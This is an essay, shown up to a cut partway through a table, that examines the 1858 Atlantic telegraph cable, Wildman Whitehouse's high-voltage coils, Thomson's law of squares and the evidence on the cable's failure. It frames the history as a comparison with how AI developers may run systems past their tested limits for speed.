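# Running a system past its tested limits for speed: the 1858 Atlantic telegraph cable and AI development

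## The 1858 cable, the usual story and the question about AI

The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic ran from Valentia Island, off the south-west coast of Ireland, to Trinity Bay in Newfoundland, nearly 2,000 miles away. The Atlantic Telegraph Company, a British firm with an American promoter, finished laying it on 5 August 1858 after repeated failures, but it had stopped working by early September.

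In the usual story, Wildman Whitehouse, the company's electrician, wanted faster signals, so he put about 2,000 volts on the 1858 cable and destroyed it within three weeks. Bright (1903), in *The Story of the Atlantic Cable*, gave an early version in which Whitehouse believed in high voltages, the insulation could not withstand them, and the signals faded. PBS's *Edward Whitehouse (1816-1890)* is harsher, and describes him as an incompetent amateur whose coils burned the insulation out. Little (2021), in *The First Transatlantic Telegraph Cable Was a Bold, Short-Lived Success*, repeats the figure of 2,000 volts, but also quotes the historian Cassie Newland, who thinks the cable was "half shot" before the ships had loaded it.

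The evidence supports only part of this. Whitehouse did send very high-voltage pulses into the cable, and the historian Bruce Hunt thinks they most likely made existing damage worse (*Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, 2021). But the cable was already faulty, and Whitehouse used the pulses steadily for only a few days at the Irish end. The historian William Ashworth tells the standard version in the Linda Hall Library's *E.O. Wildman Whitehouse* (2024), but then concedes that nobody really knows whether Whitehouse deserves the blame.

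The figure of 2,000 volts usually given for the coils may well be too low. Hunt points out that many books repeat it and cite no basis for it. Cromwell Varley, a telegraph engineer who tested the coils at Valentia, told an official inquiry in 1860 that they could throw a spark across a quarter-inch gap, which implies something over 10,000 to 15,000 volts in modern units. Nobody can now measure their voltage, because none of the coils seems to have survived. People long thought that the Science Museum in London had one, but its catalogue entry, *Whitehouse's induction coil, 1858*, now carries a correction from the researcher Allan Green saying that it is not one of the coils that worked the cable.

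### The company and its people

Cyrus Field, the cable's promoter, was 34 and already rich from the paper trade when he met Frederic Gisborne in January 1854. Gisborne was a telegraph engineer who needed money for a line across Newfoundland. Urgent news then took about ten days to cross from England to New York by steamship, and Gisborne hoped to save a day or more by picking it up at the eastern edge of North America. Field looked at a globe and wondered why the line should stop there. He knew almost nothing about undersea cables, and according to Hunt, the obstacles didn't put him off because he knew too little about them.

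Field found his money and his engineers in Britain, where he worked with John Watkins Brett, whose company had laid the first cable across the English Channel. They raised £350,000 in shares of £1,000 each. The prospectus forecast a yearly return of more than 40 per cent and a working telegraph by the following summer. That left about ten months to design, make, test and lay a cable more than six times longer than any before it. Brett later said that Field had insisted on the date, and admitted that the rush had caused many of the project's troubles.

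The engineer was Charles Tilston Bright. His son wrote the 1903 history, so its claim that the engineers handed the cable over to Whitehouse "in perfect condition" may not be impartial. Bright had been chief engineer of a British telegraph company at 22. His department handled the machinery, the laying and any repairs. He was knighted at 26, within weeks of the landing.

Whitehouse was a surgeon with a good practice in Brighton who took up electrical experiments in his mid-thirties. Brett paid for his equipment and gave him access to long lengths of new cable before they were shipped abroad. Whitehouse concluded that retardation, the delay and smearing of a pulse as it travels along an undersea wire, would be much less severe than people feared, which pleased investors. He gave up medicine in 1856, and the company made him its electrician at £1,000 a year, in charge of testing the cable and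 of the instruments that would work it. Those instruments were largely his own patented designs, and he stood to share in the profits, so he had both pride and money at stake.

Whitehouse had less power than popular accounts often give him. Little calls him the chief engineer, which was Bright's post. PBS says Field chose him to supervise the cable's design. Hunt shows from the company's minute book that a committee of three businessmen recommended the design. Whitehouse preferred a different sample with somewhat thicker insulation, but the board overruled him.

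William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was professor of natural philosophy (physics) at Glasgow. He had argued with Whitehouse in print over how slow a long cable would be. They made peace late in 1856, and that December the company's Glasgow shareholders elected Thomson to the board. Directors did not have to run the electrical side, but Whitehouse's doctor forbade Whitehouse to sail, and Thomson went in his place on every attempt. The two men were on better terms than legend suggests. In November 1857 Thomson asked how to propose Whitehouse for the Royal Society, and he later urged the board to reconsider its decision to dismiss Whitehouse.

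### How the cable carried a message

The conductor at the centre of the cable was a strand of seven thin copper wires twisted together. *The First Transatlantic Telegraph Cable Was a Bold, Beautiful Failure* (Marsh, 2019) gives its width as 0.083 inch. Three coats of gutta-percha, a natural plastic that comes from tree latex and softens with heat, insulated the strand. Seawater conducts electricity, so it will drain a signal away through any weak place in the insulation. Telegraph engineers called such a place a fault.

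A layer of tarred yarn covered the gutta-percha, and an armour of eighteen strands of iron wire surrounded the yarn and took the strain while the cable was lowered. The finished cable was only about five-eighths of an inch thick but weighed a ton per nautical mile. No ship afloat could hold the 2,500 miles that the company ordered, so the British warship *Agamemnon* carried one half and the American *Niagara* the other.

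To send a signal, an operator briefly connected the copper conductor to a source of electricity. A pulse of current travelled along the conductor to a receiver at the far end, and the current returned through the earth and the sea. Each letter had its own pattern of pulses.

The company had planned to use Whitehouse's apparatus for all of this. R. J. Mann, a physician turned science writer, described it in a promotional pamphlet of 1857. The website History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications reprints part of the pamphlet under the title *The Atlantic Telegraph*. A large battery fed an induction coil, a device that turns battery current into short pulses of very high voltage. The battery current passed through a thick wire wound around an iron bar and magnetised the bar. The changing magnetism produced a brief, intense current in several miles of finer wire, which went into the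 cable. At the other end the pulse, now faint, magnetised a second piece of iron, which swung a small pivoted magnet one way or the other. The swing switched a local battery on or off, and that battery marked the message on a paper tape. Telegraphers call this kind of receiver a relay.

Whitehouse's relays did not work. Thomson later testified that the longest complete word Valentia ever received entirely on a relay was "be". After a few days the operators switched to Thomson's mirror galvanometer, a receiver that shows very small currents by moving a spot of reflected light. One man watched the spot and called out its movements while another recorded them on a tape using a key and a local battery. Whitehouse posted some of these tapes to London without mentioning how he had got them, and the directors assumed that his relays had made the marks.

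### What happened, and when

The dates below follow Hunt, who worked from the company's minutes, its published letters and a journal kept at the Valentia station.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October 1856 | Field and Brett register the Atlantic Telegraph Company |
| 5–11 August 1857 | First attempt, starting from Ireland. The cable snaps almost at once, and again after 335 miles |
| Winter 1857–58 | The company stores the remaining cable near Plymouth and orders 900 miles more |
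| 26–29 June 1858 | Three attempts from mid-ocean all end with a broken cable |
| 29 July 1858 | The ships join their two halves in mid-ocean and steam apart |
| 5 August 1858 | Both ends reach land |
| 10 August 1858 | Valentia reads its first words from Newfoundland: "Repeat, please" |
| 13 August 1858 | Newfoundland reads its first full word: "Atlantic" |
| 16 August 1858 | Valentia sends Queen Victoria's message to President Buchanan |
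| 17 August 1858 | The board votes to dismiss Whitehouse |
| 21 August 1858 | Thomson is back at Valentia and in charge |
| After 1 September 1858 | Nothing gets through but a few isolated words |

Bright dates the first clear message from Newfoundland to 13 August, while Hunt dates it to 10 August. Hunt's date is safer because it comes from the journal of James Burn Russell, a former student of Thomson's who was on the staff at Valentia that month.

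The time taken to send the Queen's message is also a poor measure of the cable's speed. The message was just under a hundred words long and took about sixteen hours, but the transmission was interrupted. Whitehouse, convinced that there was a fault in Valentia harbour, had sent an engineer to lift the cable and look for it while the message was being sent. By Hunt's account, the operators spent far less than sixteen hours sending it. Marsh and many others use the full sixteen hours to show how slow the cable was, and Linda Hall Library attributes the delay to Whitehouse's instrument.

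Whitehouse also lost his job because of that search. Repairs belonged to Bright's department, and on 14 August the directors had telegraphed Whitehouse to leave the submerged cable alone. He had also turned away J. R. France, an experienced telegrapher the directors had sent to help him. The board dismissed him for insubordination, not for the voltage he had used, two weeks before the cable stopped working.

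Under Thomson the cable carried several dozen more messages. On 31 August the British government used it to cancel orders for two regiments in Canada to sail for India, which saved about £50,000. But the signals kept weakening. Thomson used tests to locate the main fault 200 to 400 miles from Valentia, probably in water too deep to raise the cable for repair.

### The question about AI

The charge against Whitehouse is that he sought speed by running a system harder than anyone had shown it could stand. One could bring the same charge against the companies that now build AI, but a reader needs to know a few of their terms to examine it.

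A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. To train a model, a computer runs it on one example after another and adjusts the numbers slightly each time to improve the output. In some kinds of training, each answer or action gets a score, called a reward, and the adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

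Serving means running a trained model to answer users' requests, including the hardware and software needed to do so. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, including the request, the earlier conversation and any attached documents. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little human input, for example by running programs or using websites.

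Developers test all this with evaluations, in which they give a model set tasks or situations and measure what it does. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that reports the results and the risks they know about.

Speed can mean several things. An AI developer may want training to finish sooner, a deployed model to handle more requests and longer tasks, or a product to reach the market before a rival's. The cable company wanted to send signals fast enough to make money, and it also had to meet Field's deadline. Do AI developers push their systems past tested conditions to go faster, and if they do, does the cable's history help anyone judge them?

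The committee that chose the design in 1856 asked for no electrical tests on any part of the cable, so Whitehouse may not have had a tested limit to exceed. This makes the second question harder than it looks in the usual story, where the cable had a known limit and Whitehouse ignored it.

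## Why signals were slow and what high voltage was meant to do

A long undersea cable is slow because it has to fill with electric charge before much current comes out at the far end. The copper conductor and the seawater are separated by a layer of gutta-percha, and this arrangement stores charge. A Leyden jar, the foil-covered glass jar in which early experimenters kept electricity, works the same way, and Scientific American's *The Atlantic Telegraph Cable* compared the two in May 1858. When an operator connects a battery, the current charges the nearest miles of cable first and then the miles beyond them. When he disconnects it, the stored charge drains away slowly. A short, sharp pulse therefore arrives late, weak and drawn out, and if the next pulse follows too soon, the two run together. This effect is called retardation, and Whitehouse built his high-voltage coils to overcome it.

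### The law of squares

Thomson worked out the theory in the autumn of 1854, in letters to the physicist George Gabriel Stokes. The Royal Society declined to print his paper, *On the theory of the electric telegraph*, in full, so it came out in 1855 as an abstract.

The argument needs only two properties of the cable. Resistance, r for each mile, is the voltage it takes to drive one unit of current through the conductor. Capacitance, c for each mile, is the charge the cable stores for each volt on it. Take a very short piece of cable at distance x from the sending end, where the voltage is V and the current is I. The voltage drops along the piece in proportion to the current:

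∂V/∂x = −rI

Some of the current stays behind to charge the piece, so less comes out than went in. The difference depends on how fast the voltage is rising:

∂I/∂x = −c ∂V/∂t

Combining the two gives

∂²V/∂x² = rc ∂V/∂t

This is a diffusion equation, the same one that describes how heat spreads along a metal bar heated at one end. The equation leaves out magnetic effects and leakage through the gutta-percha. Thomson thought the leakage hardly mattered in a sound cable, which kept more than half its charge for thirty seconds.

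Now suppose the operator applies a voltage V₀ and holds it there, and suppose the cable runs on a long way past x, so that its far end has no effect. The current at x is then

I = V₀ √(c/πrt) · e^(−rcx²/4t)

At first the exponential term keeps the current close to zero. Later that term approaches one, and the square root makes the current fall. Setting the rate of change to zero puts the peak at

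t = ½rcx²

This is the law of squares. Doubling a cable's length doubles both its resistance and the capacitance that must be filled through that resistance, so the delay is four times as long. On a real cable, with its far end connected to earth, the current rises to a plateau instead of peaking, but the time it takes still grows with rcx².

The resistance of the 1858 cable can be estimated from that of the Red Sea cable, which the engineer Fleeming Jenkin experimented on in 1859, before it left the works. His *Experimental Researches on the Transmission of Electric Signals Through Submarine Cables* (1862) gives a resistance that converts to about 7.6 ohms per nautical mile, with 180 pounds of copper in each mile. The Atlantic conductor had only 107 pounds per mile, so if its copper conducted as well, its resistance was about 12.8 ohms per nautical mile.

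For the capacitance there is an estimate by Thomson himself, who wrote Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Telegraph* for the 1860 edition. Capacitance depends on how many times wider the gutta-percha is than the copper, which for this cable was about 4.5, and on how much more charge gutta-percha lets a cable hold than air would. Thomson guessed twice as much, which works out at about 0.137 microfarads per nautical mile. Over 2,000 nautical miles the peak then comes at

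½ × 12.8 × 0.000000137 × 2,000² ≈ 3.5 seconds

The same calculation gives 0.9 seconds at 1,000 miles and 0.2 seconds at 500 miles. These figures are rough. Modern values for gutta-percha are closer to four than two, which would double all of these times. The copper may also have conducted less well than Jenkin's, since Thomson found in 1857 that wire from one supplier conducted nearly twice as well as wire from another, and most of the Atlantic cable used unselected copper.

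Thomson gave a simpler example at the British Association's meeting in Glasgow in 1855. A single-conductor line of about 300 miles had just opened across the Black Sea, from Varna to Balaklava, and it carried no more than five words a minute. An Atlantic cable of the same thickness would be six times as long, so Thomson expected thirty-six times the retardation. At that rate a single word would take about seven minutes. He proposed making the cable six times as thick, which would cut the resistance thirty-sixfold and leave the capacitance unchanged, because the conductor and the insulation would keep the same ratio of diameters. But the thicker cable would need thirty-six times as much copper and gutta-percha per mile just to match the speed of the Black Sea line.

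### Whitehouse's experiments and Thomson's reply

In Glasgow, Whitehouse presented his own results from two of the cables that Brett had let him use. One had six separately insulated wires and the other had three, for a total of 1,125 miles of wire. He sent trains of pulses into the wire, and the arriving current chemically marked a moving paper tape. Alternating pulses from a magneto-electric generator seemed to undergo much less retardation than battery currents. Thomson objected that neighbouring wires in the same cable might affect one another and spoil the test.

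A year later Whitehouse challenged the law of squares, which he called "a fiction of the schools", with his own measurements. He timed how long a detectable current took to appear at the far end.

| Length of wire | Delay Whitehouse measured | Delay if the first figure grew with the square of length |
|---|---|---|
| 83 miles | 0.08 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 498 miles | 0.79 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
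| 1,020 miles | 1.42 seconds | 12 seconds |

He then measured how many separate pulses a wire could carry in a given time. When he doubled the length from 500 miles to just over 1,000, the number fell only from 350 to 270. The law of squares seemed to predict fewer than 90.

Thomson replied in the *Athenæum*, a London weekly, in October and November 1856. His first letter was weak. He was sure the results fitted his theory but more or less admitted that he could not yet say how. The law describes the wire's effect on a signal, and in his second letter Thomson argued that Whitehouse's figures also depended on batteries of varying strength, the limited sensitivity of his instruments and magnetic effects in the coils of his receivers. He said the figures agreed with the theory once he allowed for these.

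Thomson also conceded that he had been wrong to blame retardation for the slowness of the Black Sea line. Using new measurements by the German physicist Wilhelm Weber, he calculated that the line should have been able to carry nine letters a second, or about 100 words a minute. He now blamed badly chosen and badly adjusted instruments. He estimated that an Atlantic cable of ordinary thickness, with good apparatus, could carry a letter every 3.5 seconds, enough for 200 twenty-word messages a day. He soon dropped his worry about neighbouring wires as well.

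Whitehouse declared victory, and he had a point about the company's prospects, because Thomson now agreed that a cable of ordinary thickness could pay. But Thomson still applied the law and had corrected only the Black Sea speed, to nine letters a second. Dividing that by thirty-six gives one letter every four seconds, close to his new figure for the Atlantic.

Jenkin's experiments later settled the question in Thomson's favour. He sent dots through 1,500, 1,802 and 2,192 nautical miles of the Red Sea cable and recorded the size of the ripple they made in the current at the far end. After a small allowance for the battery and the receiver, the ripple sizes for all three lengths fell on a single curve when plotted against the number of dots per minute multiplied by the square of the length. Jenkin trusted the proportions more than the absolute times because the cable lay coiled in a dry tank,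 and coiling was thought to slow signals.

Jenkin also found that pulse counts like Whitehouse's were so encouraging because evenly spaced dots are the easiest signals to receive. About 40 a minute were still visible through the longest length. Real messages mix dots, dashes and pauses, so each signal arrives on top of a different amount of leftover charge. He reckoned that an operator using the usual method would have to slow down to fewer than ten dots a minute to keep these signals apart. Whitehouse's night test of October 1856 was also a count of pulses. He and Bright sent up to 270 a minute through 2,000 miles of underground line while the American telegraph inventor Samuel Morse watched. Morse concluded that an Atlantic cable could carry at least ten words a minute.

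### Thick wire or thin

Whitehouse also concluded from his cables that a thicker conductor would make retardation worse. He had sent current through three wires at once, treated them as one wire of three times the size, and found nearly double the delay.

Three separately insulated wires are three cables side by side. Together they have a third of the resistance of one wire and three times the capacitance, so rc is unchanged. A single wire with three times the copper also has a third of the resistance, but its capacitance rises much less. If the gutta-percha kept its 1858 outer diameter, the capacitance would rise by a little under 60 per cent and the retardation would fall by nearly half. If its diameter grew in proportion to the wire's, the retardation would fall to a third. Thomson said it was not his job to explain why Whitehouse's delay went up, but suggested that the three wires had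 run the battery down faster.

Michael Faraday, the most respected electrical scientist in Britain, then gave support to the idea that a thin wire was better. He told a meeting of the Institution of Civil Engineers in January 1857 that a larger wire needed more electricity to charge it, and so slowed signals more. A larger wire does need more charge, but Faraday left out its resistance, which falls faster than the capacitance rises. Samuel Alfred Varley, a telegraph engineer, was among those who pointed this out, and he evidently wrote to Faraday about it. Faraday replied in March 1859 (*Faraday to Samuel Alfred Varley*) that he could not remember his exact words, but now expected the large wire to do better, because the charging effect grows with the wire's surface and conduction grows with its mass. He declined to comment on the controversy. By then Field had quoted the 1857 remark as an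 endorsement of the company's cable.

Cost and schedule influenced the choice of core more than theory did. The core that the company ordered had 107 pounds of copper and 261 pounds of gutta-percha per nautical mile, according to *Engineering Wonders of the World*. Bright said in 1862 that he had asked for 392 pounds of each. Marsh credits Thomson with this proposal as well, but Hunt found no evidence for it beyond Bright's later word and doubts that Bright ever made it officially. By the formula above, such a core would have had slightly less than two-fifths of the retardation of the one ordered. Thomson knew that a thicker conductor would be faster, but he thought the thin one was a reasonable first attempt for the money. Whitehouse was right that the sample he preferred, which had thicker gutta-percha, would have worked faster. He also asked for three months to test samples, but Field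 refused. The company did not publicly claim that small wires were better until Mann's pamphlet of July 1857, when the cable was already finished.

### What the coils were supposed to do

Because the thin conductor was already made, any further speed had to come from the instruments at the two ends. According to Mann's pamphlet, as reprinted by History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications, the battery had ten cells, each with some 2,000 square inches of zinc and as much silver. It gave an enormous current at a low voltage, so it could make the end of a pair of pliers red hot in five seconds, yet Mann felt nothing when he held one pole in each wet hand. The induction coil converted the battery's output into short pulses of high voltage. Switching the battery current on produced one pulse, and switching it off or reversing it produced another of the opposite sign.

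No kind of electricity is faster than another, but Mann thought that induced currents were, and promised that they would cross the Atlantic in a tenth of a second. By Thomson's equation, after a tenth of a second the signal in Newfoundland from even a very short pulse would have been less than a ten-thousandth of its peak strength. The coils could still help in two ways.

One was by clearing the line. A positive pulse leaves some positive charge in the cable, which blurs the next signal. A negative pulse sent straight afterwards cancels part of that charge. Thomson worked out how to do this deliberately in *On practical methods for rapid signalling by the electric telegraph* (1856). The leftover charge in a cable with both ends connected to earth is a sum of wave patterns, with one hump, two humps, three humps and so on along its length. The second pattern dies away four times as fast as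 the first, and the third nine times as fast. On the rough figures above, the first takes about 0.7 seconds to fall to 37 per cent of its size, and the third takes less than 0.1 seconds. If the operator shapes the pulse so that the slow patterns cancel, the line is ready for the next signal much sooner. Hunt thinks Whitehouse's coils did some of this by accident, because they followed each pulse with one of the opposite sign.

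A pulse of opposite sign clears the line only if its size and length suit the pulse before it. Many telegraph engineers believed that alternating the sign was enough, so Jenkin tested this on 1,165 nautical miles of cable. He compared a key that switched between a battery and earth with one that switched between a positive and a negative battery, keeping the total number of cells the same. The ripples that arrived had the same size and shape in both cases and differed only in their position relative to zero. Adjusting how long each contact lasted did work. Using strips of perforated paper to time the contacts, he got a relay to record about 45 dots a minute, mixed with dashes and pauses, through 1,500 nautical miles.

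The other way to signal faster was to raise the voltage. A relay responds only once the current reaches some minimum. Doubling the sending voltage doubles the current at every moment, so the current reaches that minimum earlier. High voltage mattered even more with coils, which sent very short pulses. Such a pulse peaks in a third or less of the time that a held contact takes, but it is much weaker when it arrives.

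### Why a better receiver does the same job

The diffusion equation is linear, so multiplying the sending voltage by ten multiplies the received current by ten without changing its timing. Jenkin observed this on about 2,170 nautical miles of cable. With 72 battery cells, the current reached 77 per cent of its final strength in eight seconds. With 36 cells, it reached 78.5 per cent of its smaller final strength in practically the same time.

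It follows that a more sensitive receiver is as good as a higher voltage. Suppose the operator applies 100 volts to the 2,000-mile cable, and the receiver responds once the current reaches 30 per cent of the peak that 100 volts produces. The formula for the current, with the 3.5-second peak, then gives these times:

| Sending voltage | Current that works the receiver | Time until it responds | Voltage across the insulation at the sending end |
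|---|---|---|---|
| 100 volts | 30% of the 100-volt peak | 0.70 seconds | 100 volts |
| 1,000 volts | 30% of the 100-volt peak | 0.34 seconds | 1,000 volts |
| 100 volts | 3% of the 100-volt peak | 0.34 seconds | 100 volts |

The changes in the last two rows save exactly the same time, but the tenfold increase in voltage puts ten times the strain on the gutta-percha. Raising the voltage also brings quickly diminishing returns. Another tenfold increase, to 10,000 volts, would cut the time only to about 0.23 seconds.

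Even these gains overstate the benefit of high voltage, because they concern only the start of a signal. A stronger pulse also leaves a stronger tail, so the relay closes earlier but opens later. Jenkin found that no change in the battery affected how successive signals interfered with each other. He added that it would hardly matter if messages reached America a minute late, as long as the same signal always produced the same effect.

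### The mirror galvanometer

Thomson's receiver came out of a signaling plan that failed. He wanted to control each pulse so exactly that a single swing of a needle could stand for a whole letter, with the size of the swing indicating which one. He got this to work through coiled cable in 1858, but Hunt says stray currents in the earth and the atmosphere made it impractical. Thomson had designed the receiver to read these swings, and he filed to patent it in February 1858.

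In an ordinary galvanometer, current in a coil turns a magnetic needle. The needle has to be long enough for someone to see it move, which makes it heavy and slow. Thomson instead attached a mirror to a tiny magnet and shone a lamp on it, so that the reflected beam served as a weightless pointer. In the instrument Jenkin used, the magnet and mirror together weighed a grain and a half, or about a tenth of a gram, and the spot of light fell on a scale 26 inches away, marked in fortieths of an inch. Turning the mirror by half a degree turns the beam by a whole degree, which moves the spot about 18 divisions. When the Newfoundland operators tried an ordinary needle galvanometer in August 1858, each pulse moved the needle only half a degree.

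A more sensitive receiver allows faster signalling, because faster signals make smaller ripples in the current. On Jenkin's curve, an operator who can read a ripple of 7 per cent of the full steady current can receive twice as fast as one who needs 25 per cent, and one who can read 1 per cent can receive four times as fast. The mirror also let a person watching the spot of light follow every rise and fall of the current, and recognise a dot even when it was just a brief pause in a falling current. A relay could not do this at any voltage, because it only registers whether the current is above or below a fixed level.

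The company spent about £13,000 on Whitehouse's electrical department, but when Thomson asked for £2,000 to finish his instruments, the board refused. It later gave him £500, so he paid the rest himself.

### Promised and achieved rates

| Date | Source of the figure | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| October 1856 | Morse's forecast after the underground tests | At least 10 |
| November 1856 | Thomson's calculation in the *Athenæum* | About 3 |
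| November 1856 | Whitehouse's forecast to Glasgow investors | About 7 |
| August 1857 | Morse's report of tests through the 2,500 miles aboard the ships | 1.25 |
| January 1858 | Whitehouse's report of tests on the stored cable | 4, with abbreviations and code |
| Same tests | J. N. Hearder, a Plymouth electrician who watched many of them | About 1 |
| August 1858 | Newfoundland to Valentia, read on the mirror galvanometer | 2 to 2.4 |

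The last row combines Thomson's figure in the Encyclopaedia Britannica with Jenkin's. Jenkin also gives 1.1 words a minute for the Atlantic cable with a relay. That figure probably comes from tests before the cable was laid, because the relay at Valentia never got further than "be". Thomson's calculation came closest to the finished cable's actual speed, even though the cable was faulty.

Thomson later maintained that the high voltage had been unnecessary. In 1860 he wrote that twenty Daniell cells, a common type of battery giving just over a volt each, would have been enough with a mirror galvanometer at each end, and that a better key would have made signalling faster. Twenty cells give around 22 volts, roughly a five-hundredth of the lowest figure Varley's spark test implies for the coils. Thomson held the patent on the galvanometer, so he had an interest in this conclusion. The record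 does support him for signals sent from Valentia to Newfoundland. Valentia had mostly replaced its coils with Daniell cells after a few days, and when Newfoundland put a mirror galvanometer on the line on 22 August, its operators reported "signals beautiful". Nobody tried the same arrangement in the other direction, as Newfoundland went on sending with coils.

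## What destroyed the cable

If Thomson was right that twenty Daniell cells could have worked the cable, Whitehouse did not need high voltage, but that doesn't show that high voltage destroyed it. The insulation had had problems for more than a year before the cable was landed in Ireland and connected to a coil.

### The cable before it was laid

Whitehouse testified in December 1859 that when he asked for three months to test samples, Field replied "Pooh, nonsense". He also told the inquiry, according to PBS's *The Committee of Inquiry*, that Field "had so much steam that he could not wait". By then Whitehouse badly needed someone else to blame, but the dates support his account. The businessmen on the design committee chose a design in ten days. The American oceanographer Matthew Fontaine Maury had recommended laying the cable in summer, and Hunt points out that spending three months on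 tests and then manufacturing 2,500 miles of cable would have missed the summer of 1857 and delayed the project by a year.

The company split the armouring of the cable between two rival manufacturers, Richard Glass at Greenwich and R. S. Newall at Birkenhead. Glass and Newall twisted their outer wires in opposite directions. A plain splice between the two halves would have unwound, so the engineers needed a heavy frame to hold it. Hunt thinks this did little harm, though people later treated it as the typical blunder of the project. The distance between the works mattered more. They were over 200 miles apart, so nobody could send a current through the whole cable until the loaded ships met at Queenstown, in southern Ireland, at the end of July 1857. The first attempt to lay the cable began less than a week later.

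By then the sun had damaged Glass's half, which had lain in the open at Greenwich before loading. On 28 June the temperature there reached 88°F, the highest in eleven years. Heat melted the gutta-percha out of many miles of cable, and workers had to cut out and replace those lengths. Where the gutta-percha softened without running, the damage was harder to notice, but the copper could sink to one side and leave only a thin layer of insulation between itself and the outer covering. Such a place might pass a test on land and still be the first to fail at sea.

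After the 1857 attempt failed, the company spent more than £3,000 on tanks at Devonport, near Plymouth, to store the cable under water and protect it from the air. The tanks leaked, so workers coated the cable with tar instead and coiled it in open sheds for the winter. Whitehouse repeatedly cut and spliced it for his experiments, and each splice could introduce a new fault. Nobody could test the stored cable under water, and a crack that would leak a lot of current in the sea may leak almost none in a dry shed.

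Whitehouse's favourite measuring instrument, which he called a magneto-electrometer, was also poorly suited to finding faults. A pulse of current went through an electromagnet, which pulled on one end of a small lever, and Whitehouse recorded the heaviest weight that the other end could lift. The result depended on the cable's resistance, retardation and leakage together, so he could not tell from a low reading which of them was to blame. Hearder, the Plymouth electrician, had built a similar device years earlier and warned that its pull was not proportional to the current. Other telegraph engineers compared a cable's resistance with that of standard coils of wire, which Whitehouse did not have. This comparison also allowed them to estimate how far away a leak was.

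The directors had plenty of warning that the cable was in poor condition. In Plymouth in May 1858, they heard reports of poor insulation in cable already aboard the ships. In June a storm nearly capsized the *Agamemnon* and left her cable badly kinked. After three more failed attempts that month, William Brown, the board's first chairman, wanted to sell the remaining cable. Field, Brett, Thomson and a fellow director, Curtis Lampson, argued for trying again at once, in July, partly because they thought the cable was decaying and would not survive another winter in storage.

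On the final voyage the electricians lost the current on the first night for no apparent reason, and a couple of days later they saw signs of a possible fault in the insulation. Both happened before anyone had used a coil on the laid cable. The company had also left its heavy shore cable, which weighed eight tons a mile, at Devonport to save the cost of hiring a ship. The *Agamemnon* therefore had to run the deep-sea cable, which weighed only one ton a mile, up to the beach at Valentia, where waves and ships' anchors could damage it.

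### Who used the coils, and when

Whitehouse connected his coils at Valentia soon after the landing and used them steadily for only a few days. On 10 August the company's secretary, George Saward, warned him from London that too much "battery power" might injure the cable. Hunt doubts that the directors knew what Whitehouse was using, or understood the difference between a coil and a battery.

Whitehouse understood the danger. On 11 August he wrote to C. V. de Sauty, the electrician in charge at Newfoundland, that if there was a fault near Valentia, most of the current from a coil would escape to earth through it. On the same day Russell, Thomson's former student, wrote in his journal that the coils were "very unsuitable" because their intensity forced current through the fault. At about this time Whitehouse switched to Daniell cells that Thomson had supplied and kept the coils for occasional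 tests. The usual story leaves out this switch, which counts in his favour. But on 18 August, after engineers had replaced a stretch of cable in the harbour on his orders, the Valentia staff reported that they were signalling with the coils again.

De Sauty used coils for much longer. According to the Atlantic Cable website, his station was unfinished and not well supplied when the cable landed, and for several days he sent only a battery current that he slowly reversed. He then set up his coils and went on using them. Whitehouse later recalled that in the early days the coil currents from Newfoundland made his relay "speak out loud". Whitehouse's letter had to cross the ocean by ship, so it could not have changed De Sauty's mind in time.

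The cable carried messages for about three weeks after Whitehouse stopped using coils steadily at Valentia. Thomson was in charge there when it failed, and Field was one contemporary who considered blaming him. On 25 September *The Spectator* printed a letter that Field had published in New York before he knew how serious the failure was. He guessed that either work on the shore end or Thomson's experiments had stopped the signals, and claimed that practical telegraphers in England thought Thomson's system "perfectly childish".

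### Why signals to Newfoundland were weaker

Valentia could read Newfoundland much more easily than Newfoundland could read Valentia. Hunt explains this with an imaginary fault ten miles from Valentia whose resistance equals that of ten miles of cable. Current from Newfoundland reaches the fault and divides. One route goes through the fault to earth, and the other continues to Valentia. Both have the same resistance, so half the current continues. Current from Valentia divides at the same place, but its onward route is almost 2,000 miles long. The share that continues is

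10 / (10 + 1,990) = 1/200

These shares overstate the difference between the two directions. A nearby fault also gives the battery at Valentia an easy route to earth, so the battery drives much more current into the cable. If the battery and the receiver had no resistance, this extra current would exactly offset the difference, and the fault would halve the received signal in both directions. Real batteries and coils have resistance, which limits the extra current, so the fault weakens the outgoing signal more than the incoming one.

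Thomson worked through a similar case in a letter to the directors on 21 August 1858, which Allan Green transcribed in 2012 from a copy in the archive at Porthcurno in Cornwall. He supposed that the sending apparatus had the resistance of 90 miles of cable, his galvanometer that of six miles, and a fault at the Valentia end that of 15 miles. An incoming signal would keep 15/21, or five-sevenths, of its strength. The transcript gives one-eighth for an outgoing signal, but Thomson's own figures make it 15/105, or one-seventh. With the same apparatus, Hunt's fault would leave signals from Newfoundland at about 39 per cent of their normal strength and signals to it at less than 10 per cent.

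Thomson wrote the letter because he had changed his mind. In London he had told the board that a serious fault near Valentia was impossible, because he thought the incoming messages were working Whitehouse's relay. The relay's coil contained about two miles of resistive wire, and a nearby fault would have drained away the current before it could work the relay. At Valentia he learned that the operators had been reading his own galvanometer, which had only 50 yards of wire. He now told the directors that Whitehouse had been right to look for the fault where he did.

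Whitehouse was still wrong about where the fault was. But anyone at Valentia who raised the voltage to overcome the weak signals faced the same problem. In Hunt's example, 199 of every 200 parts of the extra current would go through the damaged insulation, and only one would continue towards Newfoundland.

### What the voltage did to the insulation

Witnesses on both sides agreed that the coils could throw a spark nearly a quarter of an inch. Whitehouse himself gave that distance, and Varley based his estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 volts on it. *Engineering Wonders of the World* calls the traditional figure of 2,000 volts an estimate but doesn't attribute it to anyone. Hearder thought faults in design or workmanship made the coils weaker than their size suggested, but still believed a shock from one could kill a person instantly.

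Whether insulation breaks down depends on the electric field in it, which is the voltage across each millimetre of material. In a round cable the field is strongest at the surface of the conductor, where it is

E = V / (a ln(b/a))

Here a is the radius of the copper and b is the radius to the outside of the gutta-percha. For the 1858 cable, these were about 1.05 and 4.76 millimetres. The table also shows the average field where the copper has sunk to one side, using half a millimetre of remaining gutta-percha as an example.

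| Voltage on the conductor | Highest field, copper in the centre | Average field across half a millimetre |
|---|---|---|
| 22 volts (twenty Daniell cells) | 0.014 kV/mm | 0.04 kV/mm |
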